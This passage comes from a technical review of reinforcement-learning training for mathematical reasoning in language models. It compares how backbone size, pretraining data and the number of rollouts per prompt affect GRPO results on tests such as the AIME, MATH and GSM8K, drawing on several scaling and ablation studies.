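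The reported score of 43.3%, or 13 correct answers out of 30, is probably too high. Liu and colleagues tested the model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled answers with ten seeds and measured 28.0%, against 20.7% for the backbone. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports even lower scores on AIME problems for what appears to be the same 7B backbone, which GRPO raised from 4.17% to 10.83%. Results evidently depend heavily on how a model is trained and tested, even when the backbone is the same.

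MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is stronger evidence that a 7B backbone can be enough. The Chinese company Xiaomi describes it in *MiMo* (2025). Xiaomi designed the pretraining of its backbone, MiMo-7B-Base, specifically for later reasoning training and used about 25 trillion tokens in three stages:

1. General text from which Xiaomi had removed much of the low-value material, such as advertisements and job postings.
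2. A mixture in which mathematics and code made up about 70%.
3. A mixture with about 10% answers written by other reasoning models, in passages of up to 32,768 tokens.

The last stage covered about 2 trillion tokens, so it contained roughly 200 billion tokens of model-written answers. Before reinforcement learning, MiMo-7B-Base scored 32.9% on the 2024 AIME, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.1% in the same tests. Reinforcement learning then raised MiMo to 56.4%, well above DeepSeek's 32B run. Xiaomi used GRPO without the KL penalty, dropped uninformative groups, and allowed 32,768 tokens per rollout.

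Xiaomi pretrained MiMo on a great deal of reasoning by stronger models, in effect moving some of the distillation into pretraining, so MiMo does not show that a 7B model can learn to reason from reward alone. But DeepSeek's large model may have had a similar advantage. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers generated by OpenAI models, and says that exposure to large amounts of reasoning in mathematics and code helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The pretraining data, as well as the model's size, may therefore have contributed to the success at 671B.

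The table compares the 7B runs. Where Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested a model, it gives their score.

| Backbone | Pretraining | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 after | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General text | 3.3% | 19.7% | 15.7% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | General text, then 700 billion maths tokens | Not reported | 22.3% | 18.1% | *Nature* supplement |
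| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | General text, then over 1 trillion maths tokens | 20.7% | 28.0% | 8.8% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| MiMo-7B-Base | 25 trillion tokens, including reasoning by other models | 32.9% | 56.4% | 46.3% | *MiMo* |

The first row is Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, another model trained by reinforcement learning without a distillation stage. Its backbone had no specialised maths pretraining and initially scored close to zero on the AIME, but training improved its scores on both exams. A model with a low starting score on the AIME can still learn, because the training problems are often easier than the exam.

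These runs differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of pretraining. Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, applying the same reinforcement learning to Llama-3.2-3B and to versions of it pretrained further on mathematical text. The original barely improved, while the other versions improved much more. All had the same number of parameters, so the difference came from the extra pretraining.

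### How much depends on the exam

DeepSeek judged its early runs mainly by the AIME, but a model can improve at mathematics without scoring higher on that exam. Training raised Oat-Zero-7B's accuracy from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 and from 29.0% to 43.8% on OlympiadBench, yet in the re-test it scored 8.8% on the 2025 AIME, about the same as its backbone's 8.7%. DeepSeek's failed 7B and 16B models may also have improved on easier problems, but DeepSeek reported no scores for them on other tests.

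The year of the exam also matters. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) leaves the 2024 AIME out of its main results because the exam is older than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the problems during training. The same concern applies to the 7B version. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 7.3% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME, from 8.1% to 10.8% on the 2025 exam, and only from 7.7% to 8.1% on the 2026 exam. Memorisation doesn't obviously explain the smaller gains on later exams, because the model scored about the same on all three before GRPO. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since there are only 30 problems a year.

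DeepSeek's runs, which used a recipe it did not fully describe, show only that two small backbones made no meaningful progress on one difficult exam while a 32B backbone did. They do not establish a minimum parameter count, since other 7B backbones have improved on the same exam, including one in DeepSeek's supplement. The advice to start with a larger model is still sensible for a group that can afford it, because a larger model usually solves more of the training problems within 16 attempts. For a group limited to 7B, the evidence favors choosing a backbone with strong pretraining in the subject before running millions of rollouts.

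## One training recipe on models from 0.5B to 72B

DeepSeek's backbones differed in architecture and earlier training as well as size, so its runs cannot isolate the effect of size. A cleaner test is to train a whole family of models with one recipe. Researchers did this in a scaling study first posted in September 2025 and revised in 2026. They trained the base and instruct versions of all seven dense Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, with GRPO on about 50,000 maths problems. They ran each experiment three times, then checked their results on four instruct models from Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1B to 70B.

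### The fitted curve

The researchers found that one formula describes how all the models improve:

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

L is the test loss, in effect the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong. C is the compute spent on training so far, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) is a constant that sets the height of the curve for each size. The term that matters most is k(N), the learning efficiency. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−k(N), so a model with a larger k learns faster. The researchers fitted k with a second formula:

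k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the value that k approaches in very large models, and N0 is the size at which k reaches half of Kmax. For the base models, the fit gave Kmax = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion parameters.

A 7B model therefore has k = 0.135 / (1 + 13.1/7) = 0.047, and ten times the compute multiplies its loss by 10^−0.047, or about 0.90. An error rate of 80% would fall to about 72%. A 0.5B model has k = 0.005, so the same tenfold increase would reduce an error rate of 95% to about 94%.

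The table shows accuracy on held-out problems after reinforcement learning. The last two columns follow from the fit for base models.

| Parameters | Base model after RL | Instruct model after RL | k | Fall in loss from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.0% | 7.8% | 0.005 | 1% |
| 1.5B | 11.6% | 13.8% | 0.014 | 3% |
| 3B | 18.2% | 21.6% | 0.025 | 6% |
| 7B | 33.8% | 38.0% | 0.047 | 10% |
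| 14B | 45.0% | 48.8% | 0.070 | 15% |
| 32B | 54.0% | 59.0% | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72B | 60.7% | 61.7% | 0.114 | 23% |

Larger models learn more from the same compute, but the advantage shrinks as they grow. Going from 3B to 7B adds 15.6 points for base models, while going from 32B to 72B, a similar proportional increase, adds 6.7 points. For instruct models, that last step adds only 2.7 points. The researchers suggest there may be a "sweet spot", a size large enough to learn efficiently but not so large that returns diminish. A model below that size would still learn, but less efficiently.

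For the same compute, a smaller model trains on more tokens. The researchers count 6 × N operations for each token that a training step processes, where N is the number of parameters, so the compute that a 72B model uses on one token is enough for 2.25 tokens with a 32B model and 144 with a 0.5B model. This probably explains why the 32B model leads the 72B model early in training at equal compute. The count covers only the passes that compute and apply the update, not rollout generation, which would add about the same proportion at every size.

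The formula also fits the Llama 3 models, with different constants. For the instruct versions, Kmax is 0.089 for Llama 3 and 0.128 for Qwen2.5. As a result, the 70B Llama model has a k of about 0.077, roughly a quarter lower than the 0.103 of the 72B Qwen2.5 model.

In an appendix, the researchers fitted a more detailed formula that estimates the most that reinforcement learning can reduce each base model's loss. The estimates are 7 percentage points at 3B, 19 at 7B, 25 at 14B, 33 at 32B and 31 at 72B. Subtracting them from the final accuracies gives starting accuracies of 11%, 15%, 20%, 21% and 30%. By these estimates, the 32B model began about 10 points ahead of the 3B model and finished 36 points ahead. The starting accuracies are approximate because the researchers fitted the formula to the first 30% of each run, though the resulting curves closely matched the rest.

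### Whether there is a minimum size

Final accuracy rises by a few points at each step from 0.5B to 3B, with no sudden jump and no size below which learning stops. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's advice that reinforcement learning needs a sufficiently large model, if "sufficiently large" means above some threshold. But a gradual trend can look like a threshold on a test as short as the AIME, where a gain of two percentage points is less than one problem, so a small model that improved may seem not to have learned.

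The formula could not have revealed a threshold in any case, because it gives every model a positive k and so assumes that all models learn something. For the smallest models, k is so low that there is little practical difference between slow learning and failure. If the fitted curve held indefinitely, a 0.5B model that gets 95% of problems wrong would need about 10^56 times as much compute to get that down to 50%. A 32B model would need about 800 times as much from the same starting point.

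The curve also may not hold indefinitely. The researchers' more detailed formula is S-shaped, with progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then plateaus, and they describe the simpler formula as an approximation to its steepest part. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) fits a different curve to GRPO training. It has three phases, and its simplest case is an exponential approach to a plateau. This curve explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models and two group sizes. If learning ends in a plateau, extra compute cannot raise a small model's accuracy above that level.

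The fitted constants are also less certain than the quality of the fit suggests. For the instruct models, N0 is 17.3 billion in the fit meant to complete each model's own curve and 28.3 billion in the fit meant to extrapolate to larger models, though both fits explain more than 99% of the variation. Efficiency clearly rises with model size in these data, but the size at which it levels off is not known precisely.

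### What the accuracy scores leave out

The researchers ordered the training problems from easy to hard by how often a 7B model solved them. A problem that a 7B model solves half the time may be nearly impossible for a 0.5B model, so the smallest models probably reached problems they could not solve much earlier in training and used more of their compute on groups with no correct answer. Their low k could partly reflect this schedule. Choosing problems at the limit of each model's ability might narrow the gap between sizes.

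Average accuracy is not enough to determine how many groups contain no correct answer, because that also depends on how successes are spread over problems. Suppose the trained 0.5B model's 7.0% accuracy also held on its training problems, and each problem got a group of eight rollouts. If the model had the same 7% chance on every problem, 56% of groups would contain no correct answer. If it always solved 7% of the problems and never solved the rest, the share would be 93%. The true share would lie between these two figures. Larger groups would help a great deal in the first case but not at all in the second.

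The scaling study covers mathematics, and its results do not carry over to other subjects. Training modestly improved scores on mathematics tests the models had not trained on, including MATH and the AIME. Scores on programming and science questions hardly changed, and the 14B models got worse on a set of logic puzzles.

A further experiment trained models on small subsets of the problems, repeating each subset until the total amount of training matched. Final performance depended mainly on the number of update steps, and having more distinct problems made little difference. A shortage of rollouts is therefore likely to limit a project with a small budget before a shortage of problems does.

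### A newer 0.6B model and an older 3B model

The researchers compared their trained Qwen2.5 models with newer models on the same held-out problems, without further training the newer ones. Qwen3-0.6B, from Alibaba's next generation, solved 17.8%, close to the 18.2% the Qwen2.5-3B base model reached after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B solved 28.8%, and Qwen3-4B solved 41.8%, more than either version of Qwen2.5-7B after training.

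The comparison favours the Qwen2.5 models because they had trained on problems of the same kind as the test. But Alibaba had already given the Qwen3 models extensive reasoning training, and had taught the smaller ones partly by distillation from larger models. The result shows that earlier training can make up for a fivefold difference in parameters, not that a 0.6B model would have learned as much as a 3B model from the same reinforcement learning.

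Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy did not rise steadily with size. The 8B, 14B and 32B models solved 36.6%, 38.8% and 41.2% of problems, all slightly less than the 4B model. The testing conditions may have suited some models better than others, so the individual scores are somewhat uncertain. Even so, the gap between generations is large among the smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B solved 17.8% of problems, while Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 7.0% after reinforcement learning.

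### Ten backbones from several families

Comparing models from different companies gives a second way to separate size from earlier training. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models from 0.5B to 32B with GRPO. Each step used eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, or 8,192 rollouts in total. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

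The average in the table covers six mathematics tests, from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. The AIME columns give the average over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Backbone | Training problems | Average before | Average after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
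| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 43.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |

All ten models improved. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the average gain was 8.8 points at 0.5B and between 13.6 and 17.6 points at every larger size, with the largest gain at 1.5B. In the scaling study, by contrast, reinforcement learning widened the gap between small and large models. The choice of test explains much of the difference. On GSM8K, the 32B model started at 92.9%, so it had little room to improve and gained 3 points, while the 1.5B model gained 18.7. On the AIME, the 32B model gained 22.7 points, the 1.5B model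 4.1 and the 0.5B model 0.4. The held-out problems in the scaling study were also hard, since even the 72B base model solved only 60.7% of them after training. A small backbone can therefore gain a lot on problems near its level and almost nothing on harder ones.

Backbones of similar size differ even more across families. The 0.5B Qwen2.5 model started slightly ahead of the 8B Llama-3.1 model and finished only 1.1 points behind it. The 1.5B Qwen2.5 model finished well ahead of three models with 7B to 8B parameters. Zeng and colleagues point out that Alibaba used a great deal of synthetic text in pretraining, and that the Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions. Part of the difference may therefore come from responding properly to the prompt, which is easier to learn than mathematics.

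These comparisons are not perfectly controlled. Zeng and colleagues gave easier training problems and simpler prompts to the models that needed them. They calculated the averages from each model's single most probable answer before training but from randomly sampled answers after training, which could affect the size of the gains. They used the same sampling for both AIME columns.

Their reason for adjusting the problems is good evidence about backbone capacity. They trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on easy, medium and hard sets. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems became harder, and on the hard set it rarely earned any reward. Its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hard set and worst on the easy one. The two models have about the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model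 can learn from the hard set.

The researchers also varied a backbone's earlier training while keeping its size fixed. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of example answers, for between 10 and 4,000 steps, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. After reinforcement learning, the model without fine-tuning averaged 49.6. The average was 44.6 with 20 steps of fine-tuning, 38.9 with 200, and 33.5 with 2,000. Zeng and colleagues think imitating these answers limited the variety of solutions the model tried during reinforcement learning.

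SFT does not always have this effect. In the scaling study, the instruct models had gone through SFT and still finished ahead of the base models at every size. The content of the SFT examples probably matters a great deal. Zeng and colleagues used conventional examples without long reasoning, whereas Alibaba's instruct training was much more extensive.

### Two reports of failure at the small end

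Two other projects found that their smallest models did not benefit from reinforcement learning. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced a small version of DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment for less than $30. Their main task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They write in the project's documentation that the 0.5B Qwen2.5 base model "fails to learn reasoning", while models of 3B and above develop sophisticated reasoning, including checking their own work and searching for alternatives.

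The *TinyZero* documentation reports success only from 3B upwards, although other accounts often give 1.5B as the smallest size that worked. It mentions 1.5B as the largest size that fits on a single graphics processor but gives no result for it. It gives no accuracy for the 0.5B model either, so that model's failure may mean that it never learned to search for solutions, even if its score improved. The training script uses a critic network, as PPO does, so the result may not carry over to GRPO.

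The second project concerns Q, a terse programming language that banks use to analyse market data. *Technical Report* (2025), by researchers at the bank Morgan Stanley and the company Prime Intellect, describes adapting five Qwen2.5 instruct models, from 1.5B to 32B, to write Q code. There is little public Q code to learn from. Before adaptation, when given a description of a problem, the 32B model wrote a correct program on the first attempt 6.6% of the time, the 14B model 0.7%, and the three smaller models never.

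The researchers trained the models on Q code and documentation, then used SFT on 542 programming problems, and then applied GRPO with four rollouts per problem. The reward included partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. Reinforcement learning improved every model except the 1.5B one, whose scores typically fell. The 14B and 32B models improved most.

After all three stages, the 32B model solved 59% of the test problems on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4, the best commercial model the researchers tested, solved about 29.5%. The score differences they report imply that the 14B model solved about 39%, the 7B model 31%, the 3B model 16% and the 1.5B model close to zero. But they also write that the 1.5B model beat GPT-4.1, which solved 2.9%, so the 1.5B model's exact score is unclear.

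They concluded that real progress required at least 14B parameters and that 32B was the practical threshold for impressive performance. Their scores only partly support the 14B minimum, because reinforcement learning also improved the 3B and 7B models, and the 7B model finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.

The 1.5B Qwen2.5 model gained 17.6 points in Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiments but lost accuracy in the Q experiments. One set of experiments used the base version and the other the instruct version. Qwen2.5 had seen a large amount of mathematics in pretraining and very little Q, so in mathematics the model produced correct answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

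The rollout budgets also differed, since *Technical Report* gives 60 rollouts per training round (15 problems with four attempts at each) and the mathematics experiments used 8,192 per step. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 60 rollouts will contain a correct answer less than half the time, while 8,192 will contain about 82 correct answers. Partial credit would have given the Q model some additional signal. Even so, these experiments cannot separate the effect of a weak backbone from that of a small rollout budget.

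## What changes when the number of rollouts changes

The experiments in this section keep the backbone fixed and vary the group size G, the number of rollouts per prompt. If a weak backbone fails only because its few rollouts contain no correct answer, more rollouts should help. Several studies found that G makes little difference, but in another, raising G from 16 to 512 got a stalled 1.5B model improving again.

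### From 1 rollout to 64 on models of 0.5B and 1B

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained three small instruct models (Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B) on GSM8K and on MATH. Each step used 32 problems, so a larger G also meant more rollouts in total. The table shows accuracy on unseen problems after training.

| Model | Problems | G = 1 | G = 8 | G = 64 |
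|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 48% | 56% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| OLMo-2-1B | GSM8K | 65% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH | 30% | 34% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH | 31% | 33% | 37% |
| OLMo-2-1B | MATH | 19% | 21% | 23% |

In the G = 1 column, the model learned from one rollout per problem but generated eight in order to calculate that rollout's advantage.

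Going from 8 rollouts to 64 takes eight times as much generation, and it changed accuracy on new problems by between −1 and +9 points. Accuracy on the training problems rose much more, so part of the effect of the extra rollouts was a closer fit to the training set. As the number of rollouts rose from 1 to 64, the Llama model went from 51% to 77% on the MATH problems it trained on, but only from 31% to 37% on new ones.

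OLMo's result on MATH is the most relevant to weak backbones. The model scored 19% both before and after training with a simplified recipe that used one rollout per problem and the raw reward in place of an advantage. Training with 64 rollouts raised the score only to 23%. A shortage of correct answers probably does not explain the failure, because a model that is right 19% of the time should produce many groups with both correct and incorrect answers, unless its successes all fall on the same few problems.

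The same stripped-down recipe raised all three models' GSM8K scores from 0–2% to 45–60%. Some of that gain probably did not come from better arithmetic. Before training, the Qwen model scored 0% on GSM8K but 22% on MATH, which is harder, so it may have mainly needed to learn the expected answer format, and a model can learn that from very few rollouts.

### The same total, divided differently

With a fixed budget, a trainer must choose between more problems per step and more attempts at each. Xie and colleagues kept the total at 256 rollouts per step and tried every split from 256 problems with one attempt each to one problem with 256 attempts. Eight attempts at each of 32 problems was at or near the best, scoring 1 to 16 points higher than one attempt at each of 256 problems.

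Above eight rollouts per prompt, the split between prompts and rollouts seems to matter less. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per prompt on an 8B model, adjusting the number of prompts to keep the total number of rollouts constant. They fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against compute to each setting, with one parameter for the ceiling and another for how efficiently the model approaches it. The curves were essentially the same. They call the split a second-order choice at moderate batch sizes and suspect that differences may appear at batches of 2,000 or more.

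This test compares ways to divide a budget, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget would help. In separate runs, Khatri and colleagues found that models trained on larger batches of prompts learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. They also tested only a fourfold range of G, on a backbone far larger than the 0.5B and 1B models.

If the total number of attempts is fixed, more attempts per problem means fewer distinct problems, which also seems to do little harm. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the study of seven Qwen2.5 sizes described earlier, found no significant harm from repeating a small set of problems up to 25 times, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

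### 512 rollouts per prompt on a stalled 1.5B model

The main evidence for very large groups of rollouts comes from Nvidia's *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). *BroRL* continued training a 1.5B model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per prompt. One run kept 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 rollouts per step. The other used 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts, or 65,536 per step.

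| Continued training | Extra steps | Hours on 64 H100 processors | Rollouts generated | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| G = 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| G = 512 | 107 | 98.1 | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| G = 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Reasoning Gym is a collection of puzzle-like tasks. With roughly the same number of rollouts, the run with large groups scored higher on all three tests and finished about 36 hours sooner.

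Two effects account for the time saved. Generating 512 answers to one prompt at once eases the memory bottleneck described earlier, and throughput rose from 36.5 to 72.4 rollouts per second. Larger groups were also informative more often, so 62% of the rollouts were usable instead of 41%. Together, these effects raised the number of usable rollouts per second from about 15 to 45. The time needed for a larger G may therefore rise less than proportionally, at least on hardware like this.

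Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which the policy chooses one option from a fixed list, some of them correct. After one update, the total probability of the correct options changes by:

ΔQ = (η/G) × [(Rc − S) · Qneg · A + (S − Rw) · Qpos · B + S · (Qpos · Uneg − Qneg · Upos)]

Here η is the learning rate, Rc and Rw are the rewards for correct and wrong options, and Qpos and Qneg are the total probabilities of the correct and wrong options. A and B are the sums of squared probabilities of the correct and wrong options that the group sampled, and Upos and Uneg are the same sums for the options it did not sample. S is the sum of the sampled options' rewards, each weighted by its probability.

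The parts with A and B are never negative, because raising a sampled correct option or lowering a sampled wrong one can only help. The part with Upos and Uneg can be positive or negative. Probabilities must add up to one, so when a group earns mostly positive rewards, the update takes probability from every option the group did not sample, including correct ones. An option with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^G on average to the unsampled sums, and this contribution shrinks as G grows. For an option with a probability of 1%, it is 85% of p² at G = 16 and less than 1% of p² at G = 512. In a simulation with 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct, small groups sometimes lowered the probability of correct options, but very large groups did not.

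The simulated policy picks a single token, while a language model writes solutions of thousands of tokens, so the argument makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish how large its effect is. The measured gains are small. At equal compute, the run with large groups scored 0.33 percentage points higher across more than 10,000 test problems, a statistically reliable difference.

Besides changing G, the experiment used eight times as many rollouts per step, and Liu and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which implies a rate about 2.8 times as high. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the larger batch, as it did for Khatri and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested no group size between 16 and 512. They also started with a capable reasoning model, so the result shows that many rollouts can extend the training of a good 1.5B model,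 but it doesn't show that they can make a poor one good.

### Easy problems and hard problems

A small experiment by Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* helps explain why the results differ. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct attempt each MATH training problem 12 times. They called problems with 1 to 4 correct attempts hard, 5 to 8 medium and 9 to 11 easy, and dropped those the model always or never solved. They then trained the model separately on 1,400 problems of each kind with G = 4, 8 and 16, nine runs in all, and tested each trained model with 256 attempts per problem on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

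Average accuracy over the 256 attempts, an estimate of pass@1, rose slightly with G in every case. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once, fell with G when the training problems were easy, rose with G when they were hard, and peaked at G = 8 when they were of medium difficulty.

The number of informative groups cannot explain the contrast. By the formula given earlier, about 29% of groups are informative at G = 4 and 75% at G = 16, whether a problem's success rate is 1 in 12 or 11 in 12. The difference is in what the model learns from those groups. Yu and colleagues argue that more signal on easy problems makes the model repeat familiar templates, which raises accuracy only on similar problems. On hard problems, the model has to strengthen solutions that it rarely finds.

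Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average accuracy is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99%. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, average accuracy rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 50%. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that pass@k loses more when success is spread more unevenly over the test problems.

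However, a larger G also meant more training in these runs. Yu and colleagues fixed the batch at 256 rollouts and went through each set of problems five times, so the runs with G = 16 used 112,000 rollouts and the runs with G = 4 used 28,000. On easy problems, training took 16.4 hours with G = 16 and 5.0 hours with G = 4. The drop in pass@256 may come as much from longer training on easy problems as from larger groups. Either way, four times as many rollouts raised average accuracy only slightly.

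The hard set also left out every problem that the model failed 12 times in a row, and those are the problems that make a weak backbone stall. The benefit of more rollouts on hard problems therefore applies to those the model solves roughly 8% to 33% of the time.

### Rare solutions that small groups miss

Averages can also hide a loss within a single problem. As an earlier section explained, an informative group may contain a common correct method and no example of a rare one. Plyusov and colleagues calculate the chance of this as:

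P(miss) = (1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

Here p is the success rate and τ is the part of it that comes from the rare method. The formula starts with the chance that no rollout uses the rare method, then subtracts the chance that every rollout uses a common correct method and the chance that every rollout is wrong.

The chance first rises with G and then falls, because very small groups are often uninformative and so rarely do harm, while very large groups usually include the rare method. The table shows the formula's results for a model with p = 30% and τ = 2% beside the scores Plyusov and colleagues measured on six mathematics tests after training Qwen2.5-7B with each group size.

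| G | Chance of missing the rare method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 68% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 79% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Before training, the model scored 10.9 on pass@1 and 70.5 on pass@256. Training with two rollouts per prompt brought most of the gain in pass@1, and increasing the number to 32 added 3 points. The pass@256 scores follow the predicted dip and are lowest at G = 8, one of the most common settings. The match is loose because p and τ vary between problems and change during training. Plyusov and colleagues do not claim that the formula predicts where the dip falls.

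The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, keeps G at 8 and multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.35 and a group with one gets 0.94, so problems the model already solves have less influence on the update. On the 7B model, pass@1 rose to 38.6 and pass@256 to 70.3, close to the scores at G = 32, which uses four times as many rollouts.

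Much of that recovery may come from smaller updates. As a control, Plyusov and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO at G = 8 with a learning rate lowered to match the average effect of the weights. It reached 37.8 on pass@1 and 69.2 on pass@256, closing most of the gap to F-GRPO. The dip at G = 8 therefore depends partly on the size of the updates, which a trainer can adjust without generating more text.

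On smaller models, the weighting improved pass@256 more than pass@1. With GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@256 rose from 59.9 to 63.4, while pass@1 stayed at 23.0. On Qwen3-1.7B, trained on logic problems, pass@256 rose from 74.8 to 79.4 and pass@1 from 40.1 to 41.8.

### Getting more from a fixed budget

If extra rollouts help on only some problems, a trainer can move them to those problems. Jiang and colleagues' method, VIGOR, does this during each training step. The model first makes two attempts at every problem. VIGOR keeps the half of the problems whose rewards vary most, and the model makes four more attempts at each. The set is halved twice more, with eight and then 16 further attempts at each remaining problem. The average is still eight rollouts per problem, but a problem kept in every round gets 30.

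Screening problems with two attempts works well for those of medium difficulty and poorly for the hardest. Two attempts give mixed rewards only about 10% of the time on a problem the model solves 5% of the time, compared with 50% on a problem it solves half the time. The method therefore tends to drop hard problems after two failures. Even with screening, about 20% of the rollouts in each update remained uninformative.

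The method of Yu and colleagues gives hard problems more attempts instead. The model makes a few complete attempts, then branches from points inside them. The number of branches grows with the share of attempts that failed. Each branch reuses the text before it, so a tree finds a correct answer with fewer tokens than separate attempts do. In a test with a fixed budget, the method found a correct answer to 17.3% of problems when it branched at the start of the sentences where the model was least certain, compared with 10.0% when it chose the branching points at random. But the tree gives no signal when every branch fails, because the method calculates each segment's advantage from the success of the branches below it.

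Ordinary sampling also wastes attempts by producing near-copies. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting an attempt wherever a second token is almost as likely as the first. The method continues both versions for a fixed number of tokens and deletes the new one if the two texts are still too similar, for example if they differ only in "compute" and "calculate". Training uses the method less over time, because the finished model will have to answer by ordinary sampling.

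Koyluoglu chooses problems, as described earlier, with a bandit method, which tries different kinds of problem and learns which are useful for training. The table compares the results of the four approaches.

| Method | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive allocation (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | GRPO needed 2.3 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy |
| Progressive allocation (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, code | GRPO needed 1.49 times as many rollouts |
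| Difficulty-adaptive trees (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Similar token budget; average accuracy 22.4% against 20.7% for GRPO, pass@k 54.9% against 48.2% |
| Difficulty-adaptive trees (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, maths | Similar token budget; average accuracy 31.3% against 30.1%, pass@k 60.4% against 58.3% |
| Lookahead trees (Xing and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, maths and a number puzzle | Learning 131% faster on average; pass@1 4.2 points higher |
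| Bandit selection of problems (Koyluoglu) | Qwen3-1.7B, maths | DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts for about the same accuracy |

The savings are mostly around a factor of two and seem to shrink for the smallest models. Jiang and colleagues raised average accuracy over six tests from 29.5% to 30.1% with a 1.5B-parameter model and from 36.6% to 37.9% with a 3B model. The 0.6-point gain at 1.5B is a difference between single runs and may be noise.

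Xie and colleagues report a larger saving on their 0.5B and 1B models. They found that generating one new rollout per problem and comparing its reward with those of seven older rollouts did as well as generating eight new ones. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the Qwen model scored 48% on GSM8K when it learned from one rollout and used seven new ones only for comparison, and 56% when it learned from all eight.

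### How far a larger group can make up for a low success rate

When the success rate p is small, the chance of an informative group is close to G × p, so an eightfold rise in G makes up for roughly an eightfold fall in p. The table extends the earlier figures for G = 8 to larger groups.

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
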